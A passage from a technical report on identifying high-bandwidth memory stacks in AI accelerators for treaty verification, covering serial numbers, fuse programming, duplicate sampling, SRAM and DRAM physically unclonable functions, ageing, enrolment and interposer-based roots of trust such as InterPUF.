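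Direct access is therefore a poor way to check a running data centre, unless the agreement requires boards with a test connector. It could work at packaging plants, which have sockets for testing packages before soldering, and for a small sample of accelerators that inspectors take to a laboratory. Inspectors don't need it at the memory factory, because a bare stack has no host yet and their own tester can drive the ordinary test port.

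### How the number gets into the stack

A foundry prints the same pattern on every die of a given design, so a number that differs between devices has to be written afterwards. This is usually done with fuses, tiny elements that a tester can change permanently with a pulse of current. JEDEC doesn't specify where the serial number is stored, but it requires fuses for permanent repairs, and the stack reads its fuse settings each time it starts. The number is most likely in fuses of the same kind. Writing data into individual chips is routine. For example, Broadcom measures the best timing settings for the memory interface in some of its products during manufacture and burns them into each one.

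A fuse changes in only one direction, say from 0 to 1, so someone with access to the programming circuit could add ones to a serial number but never remove them. For two random 34-bit numbers, the chance that the first can be turned into the second is (3/4)³⁴, or about 1 in 18,000, because one of the four combinations at each bit would require changing a 1 to a 0. But a smuggler with 10,000 stolen stacks and a list of 10,000 legitimate numbers has 100 million pairs to choose from, and thousands of them would work.

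Makers could prevent this by issuing only numbers that contain exactly 17 ones, because any further change would produce an invalid number. About 2.3 billion numbers meet this condition, which is plenty. Makers could also disable the programming circuit after the final test.

The 82 bits don't include the production lot, the wafer or the die's position on the wafer. The factory keeps those details in its records, which it adds to with each round of testing. Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM* lists four rounds: the base die while still on the wafer, the core dies before stacking, the finished stack and the finished package. If the factory files all these results under the serial number, an investigator who finds a suspicious stack can trace it back to the wafers it came from. For a stack with twelve core dies, this means tracing thirteen dies, including the base die, which may come from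 many different wafers.

Ten thousand missing base dies would be much easier to recognise later if each had a serial number before it left the foundry. If SK Hynix writes the number after stacking, a die that disappears on the way has no number to identify it. JEDEC does not specify when the number must be written, so a foundry such as TSMC could write it during wafer test and send SK Hynix the list with the shipment. The two companies could then match their records die by die instead of only comparing totals. This change would probably require a new procedure more than new circuits, provided that the fuses are in the base die.

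### When everyone is honest

If makers number their stacks correctly and owners report the numbers correctly, serial numbers largely answer a verifier's four questions. The maker's code shows who made the stack. Counting the distinct numbers gives the number of stacks. Reading the numbers of the stacks inside an accelerator shows which host uses them, and the accelerator's location gives theirs. Packaging plants could record which stacks are in which accelerator during final test, when they have their own reason to read the numbers. ASSET InterTech points out that the identity code can confirm that a package contains the right dies.

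Serial numbers also help identify stolen stacks if the stacks reach an honest buyer. Suppose a smuggler removes stacks from the processors that carried them across a border and sells them to a packaging firm that doesn't know their origin. Because the numbers are stored inside the stacks, the firm can still read them, compare them with a list of missing stacks and report a match. If the buyer ordered the smuggling, nobody will make the comparison.

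A verifier could even estimate how many stacks exist from a small sample. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If a maker numbers its stacks in sequence from 1, and a verifier reads k of them at random and finds m as the highest number, the standard estimate of the total is:

N = m + m/k − 1

If the highest serial number among twenty sampled stacks were 950,000, this would suggest a total of about 997,500 stacks. The estimate would be a useful check on declared output because it doesn't require factory access. It fails if the maker assigns numbers at random, which JEDEC allows. Makers also have a good commercial reason to do this, since competitors can use the same formula to estimate their output. An agreement could require sequential numbers, perhaps in a form that only the verifier can decode.

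### When the owner lies

An owner with a file of legitimate serial numbers can usually deceive a verifier without tampering with the stack. The stack's number passes through the host and then the owner's software before it reaches the verifier, and either can replace it with another number from the file.

Suppose an owner has declared 1,000 accelerators with 8,000 stacks and secretly moves 100 of the accelerators to another site. The remaining 900 can still report all 8,000 serial numbers. The 100 that were moved can report nothing or, if queried, report serial numbers from a different declared site. Last year's report would work as well as a new one, because DEVICE_ID returns the same 82 bits every time.

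A reading that an inspector takes with their own equipment is much better evidence. To falsify it, the owner has to change the fuses or put something between the pins and the stack, such as an extra chip inside the package that intercepts the test wires and returns a false number. A government that controls a packaging plant could add such a chip, but it would need a new package design, and an inspector could look for the chip by X-raying or dismantling a few samples. An owner who only buys finished accelerators probably could not add one.

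Serial numbers give decent protection against a dishonest data centre operator when inspectors read them directly from the stacks, but almost none when the operator reports them. Unfortunately, operator reporting is the method that takes almost no effort and covers every machine.

### When the maker lies

A maker controls the fuses, the factory records and the meaning of most fields, so it can give a stack any number it likes. It still has to choose one. Take the factory from the first section, which finishes 70 good stacks out of every 100 it starts and declares only 50. The 20 extra stacks need some kind of identity:

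- If they keep the numbers under which the factory reported them as rejects, a single reading at a declared site exposes the fraud.
- Blank or invented numbers don't appear in the records, and one reading exposes them too.
- Numbers copied from 20 of the declared stacks will pass any single check. The verifier notices only after reading both the original and the copy.

A careful cheat would copy existing serial numbers, leaving pairs of stacks with the same number. A verifier that reads a random share f of all stacks has probability f² of reading both members of a given pair, so if there are D pairs, it can expect to find Df² of them. With 10,000 copied numbers and a 1% sample, the expected number is one, and the chance of finding at least one pair is about 63%. With a 3% sample, the expected number is nine, and detection is nearly certain.

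Checking a sample of serial numbers for duplicates works surprisingly well, but it has two weaknesses. The first is collecting reliable readings, since a 3% sample means 30,000 readings for every million stacks. Owners can easily send in the numbers, but an owner who knows about the copies can report false ones. Sending inspectors to read them instead takes a great deal of work. The second weakness is that the verifier can't detect copies kept somewhere it doesn't look. If all 10,000 copies go to an undeclared data centre, the verifier reads only the originals and finds no duplicates, however large the sample.

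Serial numbers do even less to deter makers outside the agreement. The 2015 standard gives China's CXMT no maker code, but any factory could use Samsung's four-bit code. To return a false DEVICE_ID, a base die needs only an 82-bit register with the chosen contents, which is trivial to build compared with the rest of the die. If the stack carries the serial number of a real Samsung stack, a check against Samsung's records will confirm it as genuine. To detect the copy without finding the original, a verifier would need the stack to use a PUF or a secret key to give an answer that nobody can learn by reading another stack.

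## Physically unclonable functions in a memory stack

A physically unclonable function (PUF) in the base die could make a stack's identity much harder to copy than the serial number in DEVICE_ID, because the identity would come from random manufacturing variations that nobody knows how to reproduce. PUFs are mature in logic chips and promising in memory chips, but there seems to be no published test of one on HBM.

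### What a PUF is

Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026), in *DUFT*, model a PUF as a physical function that takes an input, the challenge, and gives an output, the response. Write fᵢ(c) for the response of chip i to challenge c. A good PUF has four properties:

- Repeated readings of fᵢ(c) on one chip are almost the same.
- fᵢ(c) and fⱼ(c) are very different for any two chips i and j.
- Nobody can manufacture another chip with the responses of chip i.
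- Knowing the responses of other chips doesn't help anyone guess fᵢ(c).

The "unclonable" in "physically unclonable function" (PUF) refers only to the physical object. Anyone who has seen a response can store it in a register and replay it, as a factory could with a Samsung serial number. A PUF therefore proves identity only if the response stays secret or the verifier asks for one that nobody has seen before.

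| | Serial number | Stored key | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The maker assigns it | The maker writes it, or the chip generates it | Accidents of manufacturing |
| With the power off | Bits in fuses | Bits in fuses or other permanent memory | Slight differences between transistors |
| Who can know it | Anyone who reads it | Whoever wrote or extracted it | Nobody, if the response stays inside the die |
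| Same every time | Yes | Yes | No, some bits change |

If the maker is honest and its factory is secure, secret keys in fuses would prevent the ID copying that Moyer describes in *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs*. A dishonest maker could still keep a list of the keys it writes and put the same key into any number of stacks, but with a real PUF it has no key to write.

### Weak and strong PUFs

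Introductions to PUFs, such as Herder, Yu and colleagues' *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications* and Rührmair and Holcomb's *PUFs at a Glance*, distinguish two main types. A weak PUF accepts few challenges, sometimes only one, and the chip normally uses the response internally to derive a secret key. A strong PUF accepts so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses. The verifier records some challenges and their responses at enrolment, then authenticates the chip by sending one of those challenges and comparing the new response with the recorded one.

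The arbiter PUF is the standard example of a strong PUF. Two copies of a signal race through a row of switches, and the circuit outputs 0 or 1 depending on which copy arrives first. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, so 64 switches allow 2⁶⁴ challenges.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because all the responses depend on the same few hundred small delays. An attacker who collects enough challenges and responses can estimate the delays and predict the other responses. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recounts how machine-learning models imitated several strong PUFs this way, and how neural networks later imitated more complicated designs. According to *FPHammer* (2022), a similar attack broke a PUF based on memory errors.

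*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) points out that "weak" and "strong" refer to a PUF's number of challenges, not its resistance to attack. Strong PUFs are attractive partly because they avoid the overhead of ordinary cryptography. Delvaux, Peeters and colleagues, who reviewed nineteen proposals for authenticating chips with strong PUFs, list light weight and better resistance to physical attack as the two usual promises. A base die made on a logic process can accommodate ordinary cryptography, so a weak PUF that supplies a secret key is almost certainly the better choice.

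### From start-up values to a key

The best-known weak PUF uses SRAM, the fast memory found inside most logic chips. It works in six steps:

1. The chip receives power. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters, and each inverter pushes the other towards the opposite value. The cell has to settle at 0 or 1, and slight differences between its transistors usually decide which.
2. The PUF circuit reads the cells before anything else writes to them. Most cells start with the same value every time, but some are so evenly balanced that electrical noise decides.
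3. At enrolment, the circuit picks a random secret, adds redundancy to it and combines the result with the start-up values. The outcome is called helper data.
4. The chip keeps the helper data in permanent memory and erases both the start-up values and the secret.
5. At each later power-up, the circuit combines the new start-up values with the helper data. This gives the redundant secret with some errors, which an error-correcting code removes.
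6. The circuit passes the secret through a cryptographic hash, which scrambles it into the final key. The key is the same each time and disappears when the power goes off.

Helper data can repair errors without giving away the secret. In a simplified example, one bit of the secret is 1, and the code repeats it five times, as 11111. Five cells start up as 01101. The helper data has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives 10010. A year later the third cell flips, and the cells read 01001. Comparing this reading with the helper data in the same way gives 11011, and the majority is still 1.

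Someone who steals the helper data learns little about the secret. The string 10010 could also have come from a secret bit of 0 and the start-up values 10010. If cells start as 0 and 1 equally often, the two explanations are equally likely. Real cells often favour one value, which makes one explanation more likely and leaks part of the secret. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, found that 63% of the cells in their chips started as 1, but they note that existing corrections can handle up to 75% of cells starting as 1.

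Five copies of each bit aren't enough in practice. If 10% of cells flip, the majority is wrong for 0.9% of secret bits, and a 128-bit secret would contain an error at two out of three power-ups. Fifteen copies reduce this to about one in 230 and need only 1,920 cells, or 240 bytes of SRAM. Real products use more efficient codes, which Wang and colleagues say can correct error rates of up to 25%.

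Manufacturers can also exclude cells that flip between power-ups. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) reports initial error rates of 3% to 5% in commercial SRAM chips. Excluding the cells that flipped during four test power-ups reduced the error rate to about 1%, and using 25 power-ups reduced it to below 0.1%. A factory could add these power-ups to its existing tests.

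### How alike two readings have to be

Two distances determine whether a PUF can distinguish chips, each measured as the share of bits that differ between two responses of the same length. The distance between two readings of one chip should be close to 0%, and the distance between two chips should be close to 50%, as for random strings. Wang and colleagues measured averages of 2.5% and 46.8% for their SRAM chips. The second figure is below 50% because the cells start as 1 more often than 0. If every cell has a 62.7% chance of starting as 1, two chips should differ in 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 = 46.8% of bits, which matches the measured average.

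Suppose a verifier enrols a 256-bit response from each stack and accepts a later reading if at most 25% of the bits, or 64, have changed. Noise flips each bit with a probability of 10%, and each bit of a different stack matches with a probability of one half. If all bits are independent, the error rates are:

False acceptance = Σ (k = 0 to 64) C(256, k) × 0.5²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶

False rejection = Σ (k = 65 to 256) C(256, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹²

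Here C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. The verifier would wrongly accept one stack in 4 quadrillion and wrongly reject one in about 670 billion. If it checked 47 million stacks (the earlier estimate for Nvidia's 2026 output) every day for a century, it would make two or three false rejections on average.

Searching for duplicates is harder than checking one stack against its own record. A set of 47 million stacks contains 1.1 quadrillion pairs, so even with perfectly random bits there is roughly a one-in-four chance that some pair matches by accident. With the between-chip distance that Wang and colleagues measured, the false acceptance rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻¹³, and the verifier should expect about 600 accidental pairs. A 512-bit response solves this problem. A registry that compares keys derived from the responses also avoids it if the keys contain enough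 randomness.

False rejections depend heavily on the noise:

| Bits that flip | Genuine stacks rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 670 billion |
| 13% | 1 in 14 million |
| 20% | 1 in 50 |

Some bits flip more often than others, so *A statistical noise model for a class of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014) gives each cell its own error rate. At the same average error rate, very bad readings are then slightly rarer than in the example. The bigger danger is that heat or ageing raises the average error rate for a whole stack at once.

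### In the base die

SRAM PUFs should carry over to a logic base die with little new research, because engineers developed them on logic chips. *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues) found them reliable on 16nm, 14nm and 7nm processes with fin-shaped transistors, and temperature made little difference. SK Hynix's 12nm-class base die is close to that range. Samsung's 4nm die is below it, as a 3nm die would be, but nothing suggests that SRAM stops varying at those sizes. Delay PUFs should carry over too, since they consist of ordinary logic gates and wires.

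The base die would need an SRAM block reserved for this purpose. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, looked for usable start-up values in chips already on sale. They found them in an older Nvidia graphics chip but not in a newer one. They also found none in the AMD processor they studied most closely, where they couldn't access any untouched start-up values even in the earliest stages of booting. A base die could easily have the same problem if its self-test clears all buffers at start-up.

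*Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) reports that one commercial PUF unit takes around 100,000 logic gates. At 12nm-class densities of several million gates per square millimetre, the unit would occupy a few hundredths of a square millimetre on a base die of about 140 square millimetres. According to the same survey, SRAM PUFs need a power-up that the system can control, which some applications can't accept. A memory stack powers up whenever its host does, so it can derive its key then and keep it until the power goes off.

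The independent test by Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, is useful because Wang and colleagues worked for Intrinsic ID, a company that sells SRAM PUFs. They enrolled 28 microcontroller boards at 25°C and read them again at three temperatures. The two models in the test belong to the same product family, yet one was clearly noisier:

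| Chips | Conditions | Bits that changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (Wang and colleagues) | Room temperature, new and after two years | 2.5%, 3.0% |
| 14 of the better model (Zeinzinger and colleagues) | 10°C, 25°C, 50°C | 5.3%, 3.9%, 5.4% |
| 14 of the noisier model (Zeinzinger and colleagues) | 10°C, 25°C, 50°C | 6.8%, 4.2%, 7.7% |

The worst single reading, at 50°C, had 11.4% of its bits wrong. The 2018 vehicle survey reports about 6% at 25°C and 8% at both −40°C and 85°C. All these figures are well under the 25% that error correction can handle. But two such similar chips differ enough that a maker would have to test its own base die before relying on published numbers.

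### In the core dies

The core dies contain billions of memory cells that vary from die to die, so they can serve as a PUF without any new circuit. A DRAM cell stores its bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller must refresh it many times a second. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2026) lists several ways to make a PUF from DRAM cells, including ones based on start-up values, retention failures and access timing.

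A PUF based on start-up values works as it does in SRAM and needs a power cycle for every reading. For a retention PUF, the controller stops refreshing part of the memory, waits, and records which cells have lost their data. This takes longer in a cooler chip. *The DRAM Latency PUF* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2018) reports that collecting enough failures from 64 kilobytes took 13 seconds on average at 70°C and 126 seconds at 55°C.

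One proposed method uses access timing. The controller fills 8 kilobytes with ones and reads them back before the amplifiers have finished sensing the charge. Tiny differences in the capacitors, wires and amplifiers determine which cells return the wrong value. The controller repeats this 100 times and keeps the cells that failed at least ten times. The procedure takes 88 milliseconds.

Only a small share of cells fail, so the distance used in the last example would be misleading here. Two chips with one failed cell each, in different places, would differ in just 2 bits. DRAM researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which is the number of cells that failed in both readings divided by the number that failed in either. It is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no failed cells in common.

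Kim and colleagues tested 223 LPDDR4 chips, a type made for phones, from three manufacturers. At 70°C, two readings of the same piece of memory never had a similarity score below 0.65, and readings of different pieces never scored above 0.25, which leaves a wide gap for a threshold. Over the tested range of 55°C to 70°C, readings of the same piece became less alike as the temperature moved away from the enrolment temperature. One manufacturer's chips were much more sensitive to temperature than the others'.

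A newer method depends even more on who made the chip. *In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (Başer, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes opening several rows with opposite contents at once, which leaves the amplifiers nearly balanced, so that small differences between them determine the result. Across 112 DDR4 chips at 50°C, similarity scores averaged 0.89 to 0.95 for readings from the same device and 0.02 to 0.04 for readings from different devices. All of these chips came from SK Hynix, and the method did not work on any of the Samsung or Micron chips tested.

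The closest experiment on HBM measured read disturbance rather than testing a PUF. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) repeatedly opened rows in six HBM2 stacks until bits in neighbouring rows flipped. Every row they tested had such errors, and the average share of flipped bits, for the worst data pattern, ranged from 0.80% in one stack to 1.28% in another. HBM cells therefore vary measurably between stacks. A PUF also needs the same cells to flip each time, which the published error rates can't show, but a laboratory with this equipment could probably check this quickly. The group had to switch off the stacks' error correction, which would have repaired some of the errors, so the pattern would be harder to see in a stack where the host can't switch it off.

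A PUF that uses the DRAM in the core dies could work in stacks that already exist, including the stockpiled Samsung ones, if their owners present them for enrolment and the host can change the memory's timing. This is a big advantage for a verifier, because a new circuit in the base die would work only in stacks built with it.

The host sees every response from a DRAM PUF, so an owner who controls the host can record the responses and replay them after moving the stack elsewhere. Recording a whole 36-gigabyte stack in 8-kilobyte pieces, at 88 milliseconds each, would take about five days, or a few hours if the channels work in parallel. Like a serial number, a DRAM PUF is therefore weak evidence unless inspectors read it with their own equipment.

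A custom base die containing the memory controller could remove this weakness. It could test the core dies itself, keep the responses internal and check that it is still attached to the same dies. The 2026 patent *Multi-die physically unclonable function entropy source* describes a more direct link, in which a single PUF is split between two stacked dies. Similar ideas exist for tying a stack to its interposer.

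### Heat and ageing

HBM runs hot, and Olgun and colleagues kept one of their stacks at 82°C, well above any temperature in the Zeinzinger test. Zeinzinger and colleagues explain that an SRAM PUF's reliability depends on the difference between the temperatures at enrolment and at the later reading. A maker could therefore enrol stacks warm, at perhaps 50°C, so that neither a cold start nor a hot restart would be far from the enrolment temperature. Başer and colleagues recommend recording several responses at different temperatures.

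Under a treaty, a cheating owner could also overheat a stack on purpose and blame the failed check on a faulty PUF. Semiconductor Engineering's *3D-Stacked HBM Architecture Susceptibility To Thermal Attacks* covers research on adversaries who exploit heat in the tightly packed stack. The verifier should insist on a second reading after the stack has cooled, and treat repeated failures as it would a missing stack.

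Ageing is, in theory, the more serious problem. While an SRAM cell holds its start-up value, it wears out the transistors that produced that value, so the cell gradually becomes more balanced and flips more often. Wang and colleagues ran their 16 chips for two years, and the error rate rose only from 2.5% to 3.0%, but the chips were an old design and ran at room temperature.

*Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) tested four memories on a 14nm process, which is much closer to an HBM4 base die. Their error rates started at 4% to 6% and approached 13% after 18 weeks at 75°C, which the paper equates to about half a year of normal use. The paper compares this rise, 1% to 1.2% a month, with 0.74% for Wang's chips. The comparison is misleading because the 14nm figure is in percentage points, while Wang's is relative to a starting value of 2.5%.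 In percentage points, the error rates of the 14nm memories rose roughly 50 times as fast, though under much harsher conditions.

If the error rate kept rising by a percentage point a month, it would pass 25% in less than two years, and the stack would lose its key. The rise would probably slow before then. In the paper's simulation, 17.5% of cells need correction after about three years.

To counter this wear with almost no overhead, the circuit writes the opposite of the start-up values into the cells after each power-up, so that the wear strengthens their original preference. With this remedy, errors in the 14nm chips fell over time instead of rising, and the share of cells needing correction in the simulation dropped to 4.5%. An HBM PUF should include this feature, because accelerators run hot for years with few restarts.

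Ageing could even help a verifier. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) uses the growing unreliability of an SRAM PUF to recognise used chips sold as new. Likewise, a stack that has supposedly spent two years in a warehouse should show little wear. The maker would have to leave a separate block of SRAM unprotected for this check, and even then the evidence would be rough.

### Reading the secret out

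A PUF stores no key in the silicon while the power is off, so an attacker has to work on a running chip. Synopsys' product page *SRAM PUF* reports that security laboratories attacked the company's design with electron microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes without success. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and a government may have better equipment and more patience than those laboratories. It would be safer to assume that a determined state can eventually extract the key from some stacks.

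Extracting a key from the base die would do limited damage. The die is at the bottom of a stack inside a package, so reaching it would probably destroy the stack or at least make it unsellable. Each successful attack would also yield the identity of only one stack, so a cheat who wants to disguise 10,000 stacks would need to extract 10,000 keys, whereas 10,000 serial numbers could be copied in a small file.

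A design flaw would be much worse than an attack with a microscope. If the base die leaks its key through the test port, or lets the host read the SRAM before the circuit has erased it, an owner could use software to collect the keys of a whole data centre. Zeinzinger and colleagues warn that anyone can read the response from memory if the chip doesn't overwrite it after use. Independent experts would have to examine the design before production, because nobody can repair the circuit in a finished die.

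### Who enrols the stack

A verifier can trust a PUF only as far as it trusts the enrolment. Imam and colleagues call for enrolment in a completely secure environment, and under a treaty the maker's own factory can't simply be assumed to be one.

The simplest fraud is to build a die without a PUF. A maker could store a key it chose in fuses and report the matching public key to the registry. From outside, the die would behave exactly like a genuine one, and the maker could produce as many copies as it wanted. Inspectors could catch this by taking random dies apart and comparing the circuits with the declared design. This is slow, but a small sample is enough because all dies of one design share the same layout.

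Enrolling base dies at the foundry would make the fraud harder. TSMC could enrol SK Hynix's base dies during wafer test, with an inspector present, before SK Hynix receives them. Like the cross-check on wafer counts, this wouldn't work for most of Samsung's stacks, so inspectors would need to be in Samsung's own factory.

DRAM PUFs are harder to fake at enrolment, because an inspector can measure the core dies directly and the errors are a physical property of the memory. A registry could record both kinds of response for each stack. Measuring a few regions of each core die would be enough and would add perhaps several seconds of testing per stack.

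### Which of the verifier's questions a PUF answers

If enrolment is honest, a PUF gives good evidence of who made a stack, even when a factory outside the agreement has copied a real Samsung serial number.

A PUF can't show how many stacks a factory has made. A factory that finishes 70 stacks and declares 50 would enrol only those 50. An inspector who found one of the other 20 at a declared site would notice at once, because it would have no record in the registry. But if all 20 went to a secret site, the registry would show no discrepancy. The random sampling that catches duplicate serial numbers wouldn't help either, because there would be no duplicates.

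A PUF does not reveal where a stack is. But if each stack derives a secret key from its PUF, an owner who secretly moves 100 accelerators can't respond to the verifier's challenges for their 800 stacks from a file. The stacks have to generate the responses themselves, so the owner must keep them powered and connected and relay the challenges to them. The owner therefore can't sell the stacks to somebody who won't cooperate, but can still run them in another country.

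The PUF has no direct channel to the verifier, so its responses pass through the owner's host, just as serial numbers do. The die therefore has to sign a fresh message with its key, so that the host can block or delay the message but not forge it.

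## Identity in the interposer and the package

All the stacks in a package sit on the same interposer, so one identity circuit there could serve stacks from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. But most interposers in AI accelerators have no transistors, so for now the base die is a better place for a stack's identity. A verifier should still want an identity for the package, because a record of which stacks went into which package can reveal that someone has swapped a stack.

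### What lies between the stack and the host

A passive interposer contains only wiring and sometimes capacitors that steady the power supply. An active interposer also has transistors, so it is a large, mostly empty chip. A bridge is a small piece of silicon that carries the dense wiring between two neighbouring dies. It is embedded in a cheaper material that carries everything else. The production dates in this table come from TSMC's *CoWoS* and Intel's *Semiconductor Chip Packaging*.

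| Type | Example | Volume production since | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, silicon | TSMC CoWoS-S | 2012 | A visible mark; wires for a PUF whose other circuits are in the dies above |
| Passive, polymer and copper | TSMC CoWoS-R | 2023 | The same |
| Bridges | Intel EMIB, TSMC CoWoS-L | 2017, 2024 | The same, separately for each bridge |
| Active | Intel Foveros | 2019 | Serial number, PUF, secret key, attestation logic |

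Semiconductor Engineering's *What’s Next for 2.5D Packaging?* calls the interposers in use today "overwhelmingly passive" and explains why. An interposer has to be larger than all the dies on it together, so it is expensive even on an old process. Adding transistors makes it much more expensive, and the factory then has to test whether its circuits work instead of only checking for broken or touching wires. Active interposers are becoming more common in high-end AI products, but for power management and optical links.

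The leading accelerators are also moving away from the single large piece of silicon that an active interposer would need. Nvidia's B300 uses CoWoS-L. AMD switched to CoWoS-L for its MI455X after twelve years of using CoWoS-S, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*.

The four "active interposer dies" in AMD's MI300 contain the memory controllers, so they are part of the host, and a key in one of them would identify the processor. SemiAnalysis describes each as a 6nm-class chip of about 370 square millimetres with two HBM memory controllers. These dies reach the memory through a separate silicon interposer underneath, as TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging* explains. Intel (2025) describes the base die of its Foveros packages as "also known as a silicon interposer". Because companies use the word for different parts, an agreement that required a feature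 "in the interposer" would have to define the word carefully.

Bridges may gain transistors before large interposers do. Ahmad and colleagues list an "Active LSI" from TSMC, which calls its bridges LSI, among the highlights of a 2026 chip conference. An identity circuit would easily fit in an active bridge. TSMC also says that one bridge chip can be used in several products, so adding the circuit to one design could cover many accelerators. However, each bridge connects only neighbouring dies, so a package with eight stacks would have several bridge identities but no single identity for the whole package.

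### Interposers that police other chips

Security circuits in the interposer were proposed for a different problem. Companies increasingly build processors by combining small dies, called chiplets, in one package, and they may buy the chiplets from makers they don't trust. In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019), Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues proposed making only the interposer in a trusted factory and having it check everything the chiplets send to one another.

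The example system has four processor chiplets with 16 small cores each, and four memory chiplets. When a core writes to memory, its request enters the interposer through an interface that adds the core's ID. A monitor in front of the memory compares the ID, the address and the type of access with a list of permissions. If the list doesn't allow the request, the monitor drops it and returns an error. A core can't use another core's ID, because the IDs are fixed in the interposer's circuits.

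These IDs wouldn't help a verifier find a swapped stack, because they name positions in the package. Any stack attached at position 3 is "memory 3", so a replacement would have the same ID as the original.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the proposal, excludes physical attacks by malicious users, which a treaty verifier has to expect. Its results come from simulation and chip layout, not a manufactured device. The security circuits increased power by 13% and logic area by 9%, without requiring larger dies. Most of the increase comes from checking every memory access, which an identity feature wouldn't do.

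For the same reason, one of the proposal's arguments against passive interposers is weaker here. With a passive interposer, the security circuits would have to go into an extra chiplet, and Nabeel and colleagues warn that routing all traffic between chips through it would create a bottleneck. A chiplet that only checked identities at start-up would handle very little traffic, but it would still be another part that someone has to make and the verifier has to trust.

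The strongest argument for an active interposer is that a trusted factory could make it. The review *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) describes commissioning a fully trusted domestic factory as realistic, because 65nm or 90nm processes are good enough. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a supervised factory of that kind than to put inspectors in charge of a 3nm line.

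Later work in this line has mostly extended the policing. The 2026 review adds circuits that check the messages processors use to keep their copies of shared data consistent. These circuits slow a simulated 64-core system by an average of 4%. The review leaves secure boot, in which a system checks its software before running it, to future work. Other researchers authenticate the chiplets themselves. *AuthenTree* (2025) spreads the check over several chiplets, so no chiplet has to be trusted alone.

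### InterPUF

The group behind *AuthenTree* moved the check into the interposer in January 2026. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, start from a reconfigurable interposer, whose wiring passes through a grid of small switches that can be set after manufacture. The design works in four steps:

1. During final testing at the packaging plant, the interposer sends signals along two routes of equal length and records which arrives first, as in an arbiter PUF.
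2. It repeats this for many pairs of routes, discards the unreliable ones and hashes the remaining bits into a digest, R.
3. Each chiplet hashes its own ID and secret together with R. The interposer stores the result, G.
4. At a later check, the interposer and the chiplet recompute G together and compare it with the stored value. They use multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that gives the result of a calculation without revealing either side's inputs to the other.

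Leaving out a fixed label, step 3 is:

G = SHA256(ID, secret, R)

The check fails if someone moves a chiplet to another package, because the new interposer has a different R and no matching G. It also fails if someone puts a different chiplet into the old package, because that chiplet has a different ID and secret.

Under the threat model, no single party is fully trusted. It covers counterfeit chiplets, tampering by the packaging plant, dishonest system builders, and users who reconfigure the interposer. But it also assumes that enrolment takes place in a trusted environment and that everyone taking part in a check at least follows the protocol. Chiplets that are malicious by design are out of scope. A government that controls a memory maker or a packaging plant could break all of these assumptions.

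The design's privacy can also hide duplicate stacks from a verifier. Suppose a memory maker puts the same ID and secret into two stacks, and a packaging plant enrols them in two packages. Each stack will pass in its own package. The two values of G look unrelated because R is different, and the IDs never leave the stacks, so a verifier can't detect the duplicate from a registry of G values. A treaty version would also have to record a serial number or public key for each stack.

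| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Area of the PUF and its routing | Under 900 square micrometres, or 0.05% to 0.23% of five open-source chip designs |
| Area added to each chiplet | About 7,000 square micrometres, or 0.5% to 2% |
| Power of the PUF and its routing | About 0.01 milliwatts, or 0.005% to 0.072% |
| Bits that differ between readings of one chip | 1.9% |
| Bits that differ between chips | 46.5% |
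| Time for a check | 2 nanoseconds for a race, under 32 for a hash, 5 to 30 microseconds for the joint computation |

The area percentages would be even lower for HBM, because the comparison designs are tiny. An area of 7,000 square micrometres is 0.005% of a 141-square-millimetre base die. The abstract's claim of tens of nanoseconds for authentication excludes the joint computation, which is by far the slowest step and requires sending up to a megabyte over a fast link. Sending a megabyte through the stack's test port, at 50 million bits per second, would take about 0.16 seconds, which is still fine for a start-up check.

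The error rate is a bigger concern. A hash changes completely if any input bit changes. If each of 256 bits flips independently with a probability of 1.9%, the interposer would reproduce R in fewer than 1% of attempts. For R to be right 99.9% of the time, the rate would have to fall to about one flip in 256,000 bits. Repeated readings and discarding unreliable routes will help, but a real product would probably also need error correction. Tashdid and colleagues treat the helper data for error correction as optional.

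All these results come from simulation and circuit synthesis, a software step that turns a design into logic gates and estimates their size and power. Nobody has yet built InterPUF in silicon or on a programmable chip. The error rates come from five simulated chips, each with its own random delays, so they can't show how much real interposer wires vary. The reconfigurable interposer is also still a research topic.

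One part of the design could help detect tampering. The interposer sends signals down two matched routes at once, then speeds up the slower route one switch at a time until its signal arrives first. The number of switches needed should be similar across the package, so a route with hidden extra delay would stand out. An extra chip that intercepts a stack's wires and returns a false serial number would probably add such a delay.

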